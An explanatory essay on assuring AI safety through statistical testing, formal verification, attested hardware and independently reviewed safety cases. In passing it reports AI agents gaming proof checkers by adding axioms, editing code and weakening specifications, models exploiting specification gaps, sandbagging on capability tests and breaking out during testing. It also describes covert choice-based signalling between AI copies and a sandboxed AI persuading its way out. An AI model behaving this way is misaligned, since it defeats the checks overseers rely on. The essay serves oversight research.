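Statistical certification works on much larger models but doesn't provide certainty. Suppose an engineer runs a network on 999 random inputs and notes the highest output. If the engineer then draws one more input in the same way, each of the 1,000 inputs is equally likely to produce the highest output, so the chance that the new one exceeds the previous highest is at most one in 1,000. This holds however large or complicated the network is. Two tools in the 2026 competition include a method based on this idea, called conformal prediction, for networks too large for their other methods.

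A tester can treat a language model similarly by writing a program that generates a family of prompts, for instance by combining dangerous requests with various languages, disguises and cover stories. If 3,000 random prompts from the family produce no dangerous answer, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 prompts in the family would produce one. An ordinary list of test questions doesn't support this kind of claim about untried prompts. The method also needs no access to the model's weights, so an outside inspector could apply it to a frontier model today.

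Like any random test, though, this one is weak against attackers, because they choose their prompts. If the family contains a billion prompts, a failure rate just under one in 1,000 would leave nearly a million that attackers could exploit. Attackers can also invent disguises that the tester's program never generates. On Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, the method arguably offers something like level 8 for the chosen family of prompts, but for anything else it is no better than an ordinary test.

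### What theory rules out

People sometimes argue that computer science has already shown provable safety to be impossible. They usually have in mind Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

The theorem still allows proofs about a particular program, like the engineer's proof about the login program. A regulator also doesn't need a procedure that works on every program. The law could require developers to supply a proof, and the regulator could reject any system without one. Some safe systems would then be rejected, but no unsafe system would pass unless the proof's assumptions were wrong. The theorem doesn't apply to a single run of a neural network on an input of limited length, because the number of possible inputs is finite and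 a computer could in principle check them all. It is more relevant to an AI agent that can write and run programs with no time limit.

Time is a more serious obstacle. For ReLU networks, deciding whether any input in a given range breaks a rule is NP-complete, so a solution is quick to check, but no known method always finds one quickly. One can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but proving that none exists may take far longer.

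One set of tasks in the competition shows where the difficulty comes from. It consists of 100 networks, each converted from a logic puzzle of a type called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT puzzle has a list of switches and a list of conditions, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". It has a solution if some setting of the switches meets every condition. Each network breaks its rule exactly when its puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle. The winner settled all 100, but the largest puzzle had only 100 switches.

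Most computer scientists assumed that the time needed to solve the hardest 3-SAT puzzles grows exponentially with the number of switches, until AI refuted this assumption, known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in October 2026. The hypothesis had been the usual reason for expecting that verifying a network must take exponential time in the worst case.

The refutation removes an argument for pessimism but doesn't provide a fast verifier. A method can be faster than exponential and still be far too slow. For example, if a method needed 2^√*n* steps for *n* switches, a puzzle with 10,000 switches would take 2^100 steps, or about 10^30. Whether NP-complete problems have fast (polynomial-time) solutions is the P versus NP question, which remains open.

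Worst-case results also don't show that any particular network is hard to verify. The collision-avoidance networks, for example, turned out to be tractable. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, some deliberately hidden faults provably escape every efficient test.

### Whether the proof has to concern the weights

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, concludes that these methods can't currently give strong assurance about how frontier models behave, though further research might change this. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark helped to plan the document and Dalrymple contributed to it, so hostility towards provable safety doesn't explain the conclusion.

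Researchers who met again in Singapore in May 2026 reached the same conclusion. They added that the methods are not common or practical for frontier systems, but could provide high-confidence assurance for *some* AI systems. Over the year between the meetings, verifiers had improved and general AI models had become much better at mathematics, but frontier models still could not be verified.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds calls model weights "completely intractable to reason about". The competition results suggest this is too strong, since tools can prove narrow properties of a network with 138 million parameters. But he is right about the properties that matter for catastrophic risk. No one has proved any of them for a language model of useful size.

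Ammann largely agreed with him about the weights. Like Dalrymple, she replied that the proof doesn't have to concern the large model, only the formal world model and what the AI proposes to do in it. The world model might include some small neural networks, which verifiers like those in the competition could handle.

An output could pass such a check and still do something its users don't expect. If 1,024 answers would all pass, an untrustworthy AI could use its choice among them to send a hidden ten-bit message, perhaps to another copy of itself. Ammann proposes requiring proof that the answer is correct and that no other answer is. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit. Where several answers are acceptable, engineers could instead limit how much information the choice can carry.

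A checker of a few hundred lines can be enough for this plan, even though it is vastly simpler than a frontier model and Ashby's law seems to require more. The *Singapore Consensus* cites this law, a principle from the study of control systems, which holds that guaranteed safety generally requires a controller at least as complex as the system it controls. The checker, however, only has to reject every output that lacks a valid proof. It doesn't have to anticipate or respond to everything the model might do, so it doesn't need to become more complex as the model becomes more capable.

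Ammann's reply is convincing for tasks whose results people can specify and check, but she acknowledges that open-ended chat isn't one of them. A law requiring a proof about the weights would currently keep every frontier model off the market. If the law instead required proofs about outputs, these models could do only work that someone can formally check.

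## Proving the software and hardware around the model

No one can yet prove that a frontier model is safe. But the model runs on ordinary software and chips, and so do most of the systems it could attack. These are much easier to prove things about because people design them to do specific things. A proof about the program that confines an AI agent could prevent the agent from escaping. A proof about a power station's software could rule out the kind of flaw that many break-ins rely on, so that no attacker, human or AI, could exploit it.

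### seL4 and HACMS

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with each other, so an intruder who takes it over controls the whole machine. seL4 is small because it leaves file storage, networking and the software that runs individual devices to separate programs. According to Heiser (2026) in *seL4*, the first proof took 11 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines, for 8,500 lines of C code. An ordinary program of that size would contain about 9 to 26 bugs, at the usual rate of one to three per 1,000 lines.

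The researchers first proved that the C code does exactly what a formal description of the kernel requires. This rules out crashes and many common security holes, but the description itself might permit something undesirable. They therefore also proved that a kernel matching the description can stop one program from reading or altering another program's data, or from depriving that program of resources. Finally, because the compiler that turns C into machine instructions could introduce errors, they built a tool that proves the instructions match the C code.

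DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested such software against real attackers in a programme called HACMS. Ammann writes that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attack by hired hackers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. In a 2015 test, the hackers started with control of one part of a helicopter's computer but could not reach the parts that flew it. At a hacking conference in 2021, DARPA invited visitors to steal a drone that ran seL4, but nobody succeeded. These trials supplement the proof by also testing what it assumes, such as the hardware. seL4 now runs in national security systems and in electric cars made by the Chinese company NIO.

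The main obstacle to verifying more software this way has been labour, and systems such as Linux have tens of millions of lines of code. Heiser, whose university group created seL4, cites research showing that the effort grows with the square of the length of the specification. A specification ten times as long as seL4's would take 100 times the work, or 1,100 person-years. Dividing the specification into ten independent parts would reduce that to 110 person-years, but the parts of a real system usually depend on each other.

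### Where verified systems have gone wrong

seL4's proof assumes that a small amount of low-level code is correct, that the start-up code is correct, and that the hardware works as its makers describe. It covers machines that use a single processor core. It also doesn't rule out leaks through timing, in which a spy learns a secret from how long an operation takes. And no proof about the code helps if an attacker can change the contents of memory by accessing neighbouring cells very rapidly, a trick called Rowhammer.

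Researchers who looked for faults in verified software have mostly found them outside the parts covered by proofs. In 2011, a team at the University of Utah tested 11 C compilers on randomly generated programs and found hundreds of bugs. One of the compilers, CompCert, had a proof for most of its code. The team found errors in its unverified parts, but none in the verified part after about six years of computer time spent on testing. In 2017, another group found 16 bugs in three verified systems that coordinate many computers. Most were where verified code met unverified code, and none were in the coordination methods that the proofs covered.

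These faults can be subtle. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes an MIT project that used AI agents to verify xv6, a kernel written for teaching. The researchers found that the official mathematical model of the processor wrongly let one core bring back a memory entry that another core had just deleted. They also found that xv6 would have failed on hardware that followed the official specification. Nobody had noticed because people had tested xv6 only in a simulator that started up with a different setting.

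The most instructive fault was in a theorem meant to show that files survive a power failure. The theorem assumed that the computer starts with a fresh copy of the original disk after every failure, so the proof was valid but didn't cover the files people would actually lose. An AI agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that the researchers had not read to the end. They later corrected the theorem. An inspector should therefore spend little time on the proof, which a computer can check, and most of the time on the theorem's assumptions and exact wording.

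### Code that carries its own proof

In the 1990s, the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee proposed proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof that it obeys the receiving computer's safety rules. The computer checks the proof before running the program, so the user doesn't need to trust the programmer.

Suppose a program adds up a list of *n* numbers. Its counter, *i*, starts at 0. While *i* is less than *n*, the program reads the number at position *i*, adds it to the total and increases *i* by 1. The safety rule is that the program must never read outside the list, whose positions run from 0 to *n* − 1.

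The author attaches a hint, called an invariant, that *i* is never negative. The checker confirms that this is true at the start, when *i* is 0, and that adding 1 keeps it true. The program reads only when *i* is less than *n*, so every read falls inside the list. The check takes the same few steps whether the list holds ten numbers or ten billion. If somebody changes "less than *n*" to "at most *n*", the program could read one position past the end of the list, so the check fails and the computer does not run the program.

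In a kernel, where several processors change the same memory at once, experts can take months to find the right invariants, but checking them is mechanical. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's project took 102 days, while a computer with 24 processor cores builds and checks the whole proof in 81 minutes. Nobody has to read the 1.27 million lines that the agents wrote, though someone does have to understand the theorem. For the project's main result, the theorem depends on about 4,600 lines of definitions and a 21,000-line model of the processor.

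Dalrymple told ARIA in 2025 that an AI would find it much harder to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, because it must prove its code correct in all cases. AI agents still try to cheat, however. When one of the MIT agents could not prove a function correct because of a bug it had missed, it changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, a statement the checker accepts without proof. Other agents weakened a specification to make the proof easier. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) prevent both in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* by having a separate agent write the statement to be proved, freezing it before the prover starts, and rejecting any proof that uses an unapproved axiom. A regulator that accepted proofs from developers would need the same rules.

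### Tying a certificate to one machine

A valid proof doesn't help a buyer if it is about a different program from the one on the buyer's machine. The xv6 theorem avoids part of this problem because it is about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, not the source code. Anyone can compute a fingerprint of those bytes, which in practice no other program will share, and compare it with the fingerprint in a certificate.

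A remote inspector also needs to know which program the machine is running. Some chips can show this with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. The chip computes the software's fingerprint as the software starts. The inspector sends a random number, and the chip uses its key to sign the number and the fingerprint together. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old answer. The inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records and looks for the fingerprint on the list of verified programs.

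Tampering can defeat this at several points. Someone who extracts the key can make any computer appear to be running the verified program. A chip with a hidden circuit could take the fingerprint of one program and run another. If an attacker alters the software after it starts, the fingerprint no longer matches what is running, unless the verified program prevents such changes.

Advocates of provable safety want chips that erase their keys when anyone opens them, work only in permitted places, or stop working without regular renewal. Erasing the key prevents a machine from passing as verified, but it doesn't stop a thief who has already copied a model's weights from running them on ordinary hardware.

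Sceptics object that inspectors would have to take a physical machine apart and compare every circuit with the design to match a proof to it. A signing chip removes the need to do this for every machine, but people then have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Ammann treats how to match proofs to systems as an open problem. So do many security specialists, judging by *AI Security Priorities* (2026), for which Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what AI security most needs. Hardware that protects AI components while they run came fourth in importance, tamper-resistant modules for model weights came eighth, and formal verification of security properties came ninth.

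Updates add work because changing one line gives the program a new fingerprint and can invalidate parts of the proof. This used to be a strong reason not to verify compiled programs, but for xv6, AI agents repaired the proofs within several hours of each change.

### How far AI has cut the cost

In "vericoding", a person writes a specification, and an AI writes both a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. In one task, the AI must write a program that adds two binary numbers. The specification requires the output to consist of zeros and ones and to equal the sum of the inputs, but it doesn't include a method for adding them.

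In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) assembled 12,504 specifications and gave off-the-shelf language models a few attempts at each task tested. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust with a tool called Verus, and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers for routine reasoning, while Lean usually needs a more explicit proof. The tasks also differed between the three sets, so the percentages aren't a pure comparison of the languages. Most tasks required a single function.

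The 27% result for Lean is out of date. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, reports that GPT-5.4 solved 95% of a subset of 423 Lean tasks from the same benchmark. The model could take up to 50 steps and use a tool to search Lean's mathematical library, so the rise reflects a better set-up as well as a better model.

Larger programs are still difficult. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to write and verify 43 collections of connected code taken from real projects. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications within 90 minutes per project but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. For security, only complete projects count, because one unproved specification may hide the flaw an attacker needs. The unproved specifications tended to depend on the same few missing invariants. The graders rejected 14% of the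 unproved specifications because the agent had cheated.

Ganguly and colleagues built a prover around Anthropic's Fable 5 that settled all 189 tasks in an older benchmark by proving or disproving each statement. They then made a harder test from Rust programs, with tasks that include details textbook versions leave out, such as what happens when a number becomes too large for the computer to store. The prover proved 52.7% of 2,000 statements when given 30 minutes for each. Some of the rest may have been unprovable, because the test includes statements they intended to be false.

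AI can also write parts of the older proofs. In an early attempt, models trained on seL4's theorems proved only 88 of 1,077. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang et al., 2026) used a small model to prove about 52% of a different set of 660 theorems.

The xv6 project best shows what this means for a whole system. If its two authors worked on it full time for 102 days, they spent about 0.6 person-years on 6,657 lines, compared with 11 person-years for 8,500 lines of seL4. That is roughly a fifteenth of the labour per line, though the two proofs cover different things. The xv6 proof includes the start-up code and several processors working at once, which seL4's original proof did not, but it doesn't show that one program can't spy on another. The agents found 10 bugs in the kernel, within the 7 to 20 expected at the usual rate.

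Kaashoek and Zeldovich guided the agents with instructions about three times as long as their paper. Several times an agent spent days producing lemmas without getting closer to a proof, and they had to discard its work and state the goal more precisely. AI has made proofs easy to write for people who know exactly what they want to prove.

Widely used software is a harder test than a teaching kernel. Amazon has verified Cedar, a language that it and other large companies use to decide who may access what. In November 2025 Tegmark said his team was verifying Signal, which would become the first formally verified messaging app. Six months later, progress on the underlying code looked slow. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) tried an AI system on proofs from a cryptographic library that Signal uses, and described the early results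 as weak.

### What mathematical proofs show about software

AI now produces machine-checked proofs of major mathematical results, including the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Software proofs are often less profound, so AI will probably soon be able to find them for any program we like. It is much less clear whether AI can also produce the specifications that those proofs need.

Mathematicians have typically discussed the statement of a famous conjecture for decades, and many of them would notice if a computer version changed its meaning. Even so, the translation can be hard. Tan notes that a team of experts once spent a month putting a single theorem's statement into Lean, before anyone began to prove it. Most software has no agreed statement of what it should do. The owners of a hospital's records system know that it should give doctors what they need and keep everyone else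 out, but they may never have decided what happens when an unconscious patient arrives and the only doctor on duty lacks permission.

An AI that is good at proofs can make a bad specification more dangerous, because it may find a program that satisfies the wording but does nothing useful. Tan trained models by rewarding them whenever the checker accepted their work. Their score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because they learned to exploit gaps in the specifications instead of solving the problems. After Tan removed the weak tasks and let the models make several attempts, the score rose only from 9.7% to 31.1%. Bursuc and colleagues also found a few specifications with trivial solutions in a sample they inspected by hand.

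AI can help people find such errors. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy, which exposed mistakes that human reviewers had missed. Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked agents to prove rough specifications, expecting the proofs to fail, to see where they failed. Neither method finds requirements that nobody thought to write down.

### Why ARIA changed its programme

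ARIA began its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024. It had set aside £18 million of that to train specialised AI to write models and proofs. As the deadline for applications approached in 2025, Dalrymple realised that he would probably choose none of the applicants. Every frontier model of the previous year had done better than he expected, which made specialised training look unnecessary. ARIA cancelled the competition and spent the money on tools for frontier models to use.

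Dalrymple proposed a verified firewall, a program that decides which messages may enter a network, as the first demonstration. Messages sent by power grids, water systems and air traffic control once travelled along private wires but now go over the internet. HACMS had shown that verified software could withstand attack, and he hoped that AI would make such software cheaper and faster to produce. Kathleen Fisher, the head of HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

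Ammann bases her 2026 thesis on the observation that AI agents can write software much faster than anyone can check it. The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, is funding a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physical processes, chance and neural networks. It is also building databases in which many agents can work on one proof at once, and ways for people to inspect the specifications. Cybersecurity comes first because the need is urgent and the methods are closest to ready. Energy, transport and medical devices are meant to follow.

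The plan needs the AI that writes the proofs to be useful, but nobody has to trust it. One of Ammann's open questions is whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030. An AI that deliberately wrote misleading specifications would be a much greater problem than one that wrote invalid proofs.

### Whether verified tools can compete with general AI

Tegmark would like us to use verified tools instead of powerful neural networks. He says that if Yoshua Bengio invented a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, we would ask him to write a program and then verify it, rather than put him in the rocket to steer. Tegmark conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge it can turn into verified programs.

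One objection is that a company limited to such tools would lose its customers to one that sells a general model. People use general models because they can make a vague request and get a reasonable answer without writing a specification. Many valuable tasks, such as comforting a patient or judging a business plan, may never have a specification. Verified programs can also be slower. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent had replaced an efficient method with a simpler one that was easier to prove correct.

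This loss of speed isn't inevitable, since Heiser reports that seL4 sets the standard for performance among kernels of its type. The lack of specifications is a bigger problem. Tegmark's conjecture might eventually overcome it for some tasks, but he doesn't measure how much knowledge today's models can extract. Until someone does, a government that allowed only verified tools would require its companies to give up most of what they sell, and foreign competitors would have little reason to follow.

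Verified infrastructure avoids this objection because it can exist alongside general AI. A water company that installs a verified firewall gains protection whether or not any AI developer obeys the law. The protection works equally well against criminals, foreign governments and open-weight models. Verifying infrastructure doesn't require an international agreement, and each improved system is useful on its own.

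But attackers can look for whatever remains unverified. NotPetya entered many companies through an update to tax software they trusted. A verified kernel would have installed that update too, although strict separation between programs might have limited the damage. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Anjana Rajan warns that a system may remain unpredictable even when every component behaves exactly as its proof requires. A firewall also does not prevent a model from explaining virology to a terrorist.

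Verification could also help confine AI agents. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that xv6 stays safe when it runs an arbitrary, unverified program in a restricted area called a sandbox. The proof doesn't require understanding the program, which could in principle be an AI agent. Software like this might have kept OpenAI's models off the internet in July 2026. It would not have helped in Anthropic's incidents, where a set-up mistake had left the connection open. The proof also doesn't limit what the confined program displays on screen, so an AI inside a perfect sandbox could still try to persuade a reader to let it out.

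Officials therefore have good reason to require verified software in critical infrastructure and in the systems that confine AI agents, starting with small components that have clear specifications. This would reduce the damage a dangerous model could do through computers, but the model itself would still need other evidence of safety before release.

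## Deciding on a safety case when no proof exists

No developer can yet prove a frontier model safe, so an official who doesn't want to ban every such model has to judge a safety case instead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to the specific context where the system will be used, so a good case for a chat service with filters does not cover a downloaded copy of the model without filters.

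### Building a case about biological uplift

A safety case starts with a top claim, which must be precise enough that it could turn out false. The author breaks this claim into sub-claims that together imply it, supports each one with evidence, and lists the case's assumptions and known weaknesses. A safety case is structured like a proof, except that some of its steps are only likely rather than certain.

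Suppose a company wants to show that its new chat model gives novices no meaningful biological uplift. It must first define "meaningful", perhaps by claiming that novices with the model are less than twice as likely to complete the necessary laboratory work as novices with only the internet and existing tools. It could then argue both that the model can't help that much and that filters would stop it even if it could. The table shows the sub-claims, with invented figures for how confident a reviewer might be in each.

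| Sub-claim | Evidence | Reviewer's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The company has considered every important way the model could help | Workshops with biosecurity specialists | 90% |
| Tests revealed the model's full ability | Experts tested it with the filters off | 80% |
| Novices with that much help still fail in the laboratory | A randomised trial | 70% |
| The filters recognise dangerous requests | Hired attackers tried to get past them | 80% |
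| Every request goes through the filters | A code review and a security audit | 90% |
| All this stays true until the next review | Monitoring, and retesting after each update | 95% |

The company might state that its safety case assumes nobody steals the model's weights, and admit that the case is weaker because the trial used an earlier model.

### How a reviewer would attack it

A reviewer would first ask which users the claim leaves out. It covers only novices, but a biology graduate could notice mistakes that a novice would miss, so a model might satisfy the safety case and still be dangerous.

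The model may have held back on the tests of its ability. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected when pushed to. The company making the safety case would need evidence that its own model did not hold back, such as signs from the model's internal workings.

The trial is probably the weakest step. Active Site's 2025 trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of novices' success rate. About 6.6% of its novices succeeded without AI. At that rate, a company would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. A finding of "no significant difference" from a small trial is therefore weak evidence that no important difference exists.

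When hired attackers fail to beat the filters, this shows only that those attackers did not succeed in the time they had. Filters also cannot block requests that never reach them, which has happened with real safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the report, describes an eleven-month gap in a classifier that Anthropic had previously missed. After finding it, Anthropic retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low".

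Finally, the reviewer would ask what could change before the next review. Customers might connect the model to new laboratory software, or someone might publish a way to bypass the filters.

The reviewer thought every step more likely right than wrong, but the doubts add up. The case needs the company's list of dangers to be complete, the situation to remain stable, and at least one of its two lines of argument to hold. The argument from limited ability has a 56% chance of being sound (80% × 70%), and the argument from filters has a 72% chance (80% × 90%). If they fail independently, the chance that at least one is sound is about 88%. Multiplying by the 90% and 95% for the other two sub-claims gives about 75% for the whole case.

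Having two lines of argument helps a good deal, since the case would have only a 48% chance of being sound if it relied on limited ability alone. But both lines may fail for the same reason. For instance, one skilled accomplice could both get round the filters and fix a novice's laboratory mistakes. If the argument from limited ability were sound only when the filters also worked, the chance that the whole case is sound would fall to 62%.

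### Affirmative safety and its burden of proof

If a safety case has a 25% chance of being unsound, the chance of catastrophe is lower than that, because an unsound argument can have a true conclusion and most dangerous models would still not cause an epidemic. But the doubt matters a great deal if a regulator has set a strict limit on risk. Suppose the risk of a biological catastrophe is one in 1,000 if the case is unsound. The doubt alone then contributes a risk of one in 4,000, however safe the model would be if the case were sound.

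That is 25 times the limit of one in 100,000 that *Affirmative safety* offers as an example for biological weapons. Under this 2024 proposal, the regulator names the categories of risk and sets a limit for each. Developers must show that the risks from both developing and deploying their systems stay below these limits, and can't rely on the absence of clear evidence of danger. The proposal quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle, whose seals had already eroded on earlier flights. He argued that the success of those flights didn't guarantee that the next one would be safe, because nobody fully understood the erosion.

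The proposal describes several kinds of evidence a regulator could demand. Some of it concerns the model's behavior, including how it responds to attack. In a "sandwiching" experiment, a novice trains an AI to do a task, and an expert then checks whether the AI learned to do it properly or only to satisfy the novice.

Other evidence comes from inside the model. A developer could train two models that give identical answers, one of which obeys only when it thinks someone is watching, and have researchers identify the deceptive one from its internal workings alone. Someone guessing would have a one in two chance of getting one pair right, but only about a one in 1,000 chance of getting ten pairs right. A harder version would use 100 models, with an unknown number of deceivers. Passing would be impressive, though a model trained to deceive may look different inside from one that became deceptive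 by accident.

The proposal also counts evidence about whether the organisation can prevent theft of its models, whether it could shut one down in an emergency, and whether its staff take safety seriously. For assessing staff attitudes, it gives the example of nuclear power, where international teams of experts interview staff and observe how a plant operates.

Affirmative safety and a formal guarantee both put the burden on the developer, who may not deploy a system without showing that it is safe. They differ in how the developer can show this. A small program can check a proof, which leaves people to argue about the specification, the world model and the other assumptions. With a safety case, people must also judge every inference and decide how much weight the evidence deserves. A proof still leaves some doubt, because its assumptions may be wrong, but it has fewer places where an error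 could go unnoticed.

The proposal's weakness is that it sets a limit as strict as a formal guarantee but relies on evidence that mostly can't show a model meets it. Clean test runs alone can't show that catastrophes are as rare as the limit requires, and no one can convert a good safety culture into a probability. A regulator who applied the one-in-100,000 limit literally would have to reject every frontier model, much as if the law required a proof. A regulator who approved a model anyway would be relying on judgement, and should say so.

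### What OpenAI wants documented before training

Companies have begun to use the language of safety cases but have not yet adopted the standard. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) calls them "an aspirational north star". It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

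The guidelines apply before training continues, which is much earlier than release. This is sensible, since the models that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing. According to Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the documentation should cover three technical subjects:

- **Training.** People and AI agents check the training data and repair tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Researchers also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
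- **Containment.** Engineers secure both the restricted area where the model runs and the computers that host it, and keep attacking them to find flaws. They store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring.** Automated monitors should catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by a deadline, training pauses automatically.

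Once the documentation is ready, someone else checks the argument for flaws, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Auditors should have enough access to check the case, and OpenAI should have a plan to pause all affected training if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines it.

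These are good rules, particularly the automatic pause, because it doesn't depend on a busy manager deciding to interrupt an expensive run. But the executives who hold the vetoes work for the company that wants the model. OpenAI was also still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, doubts that rules are enough. He resigned and wrote in October that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He blames the culture rather than a missing rule, and wants AI companies to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

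Three other safety employees wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies after the company fired them. One had co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme, and another had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They acknowledge that different versions of the events are circulating. Whichever version is right, a dissent report is only useful if its author can criticise a colleague's project without fearing for their job.

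### How METR judged Anthropic's case

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in publishing its arguments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting against people's wishes in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. By August 2026 the company had raised its rating of this kind of risk to "low".

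The August document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), argues for that rating with eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly. Others concern misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report claims that undetected misalignment that is severe and pervasive is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds. It also claims that Anthropic has considered enough of the possible threats. The limitations it lists include that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

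The claim about unnoticed misalignment shows why a reviewer has to look at how the evidence combines. It rests on four sub-claims, drawn from experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way Anthropic trained these models, and its tests of their behaviour. Two of the sub-claims are that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is only "somewhat unlikely", yet the overall claim is that it is "very unlikely".

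Combining several kinds of inconclusive evidence can be legitimate. Suppose a reviewer initially puts the chance of hidden misalignment at 50%, and each kind of evidence alone would lower it to 20%. Four independent kinds would together lower it to about 0.4%. But if a model skilled at hiding its aims would make all four look equally good, they would count as one, and the chance would still be 20%.

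In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk low in July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

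An official should ask separately whether the conclusion is true and whether the developer has shown it. METR judged that the conclusion was probably true but that the developer had not shown it. Under affirmative safety, the developer would have failed, even though the reviewers thought the models posed little risk. In practice the review had no such effect. It came out three months after the period it covered, and Anthropic was already using the models.

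METR's reason for agreeing also matters, because it affects how long the agreement holds. Safeguards that keep the risk low may still work on the next model, but if the risk is low because the model's abilities are limited, the agreement becomes less reassuring as models improve. An official who accepted this case should approve only the models it covers, and require a new argument once their successors can do substantially more.

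METR had reached a similar split verdict before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It agreed only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

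In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low for the models of mid-July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A warning threshold is supposed to trigger action before the danger arrives, so a company that is slow to notice its models have crossed it has less time to act.

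### Whether outside review solves the problem

The survey illustrates the most common complaint about safety cases, that the developer chooses the evidence. Anthropic decided whom to ask, what to ask them and how to summarise the answers. The counting error was small, but it favoured the conclusion the company was arguing for.

Independent reviewers are the obvious remedy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments help develop outside organisations to do this work. Some outside review now takes place. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment of their internal AI agents, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors whom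 regulators place inside banks.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check, and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

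In its reviews, METR publicly calls Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it merely does the company favours. Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. A bank supervisor is backed by the power of the state, whereas METR can only publish its criticism, and sometimes needs permission to do so.

For the October review, METR relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed only minor points and none of its conclusions. The terms for the November review were better. METR saw extensive non-public data, and although Anthropic could redact non-public information, METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information.

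Even so, outsiders often can't follow the argument. In its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, published alongside the November review, METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it could help other developers go faster. In October, examples left out of the public version of the risk report had made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring. A company may have good reasons to keep biological or security details secret, so a regulator needs to see the whole case, or at least appoint a reviewer who does.

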